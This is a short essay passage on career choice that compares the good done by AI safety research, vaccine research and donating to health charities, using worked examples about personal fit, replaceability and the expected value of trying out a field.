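For somebody choosing a career, skills can easily matter more than the difference between fields. Suppose the average AI safety researcher does four times as much good as the average vaccine researcher. A virologist might be three times as productive as the average in vaccine research but only half as productive as the average in AI safety. She would do three times as much good as the average vaccine researcher by staying, but only twice as much by moving. A machine learning engineer who would be average in AI safety and very unproductive in a laboratory would do more good in AI safety.

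A third option, for somebody who can earn a lot, is to donate. Giving $50,000 a year to a health charity that saves a life for every $4,500 saves about 11 lives a year. If an AI safety researcher costs $1 million a year, including computers, and achieves the average result in the second row of the worked comparison, the work prevents 83 deaths a year. But if the runner-up for the job would have done it 80% as well, the researcher's own contribution is about 17 of those deaths, before counting what either would have done elsewhere. Using the third row, the researcher's own contribution is fewer than two deaths prevented a year, so the donor does more good.

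Few people know in advance how good they will be at research. Suppose that of every ten people who enter a field, one does 91 units of good and the other nine do 1 unit each. The average is 10, so someone who doesn't know which group they are in should expect 10, although they will probably achieve 1. After a year or two of research, they would have a better idea. Trying the field can therefore be worthwhile for a young researcher even if they will probably return to their old one, as long as they can do so without losing much.
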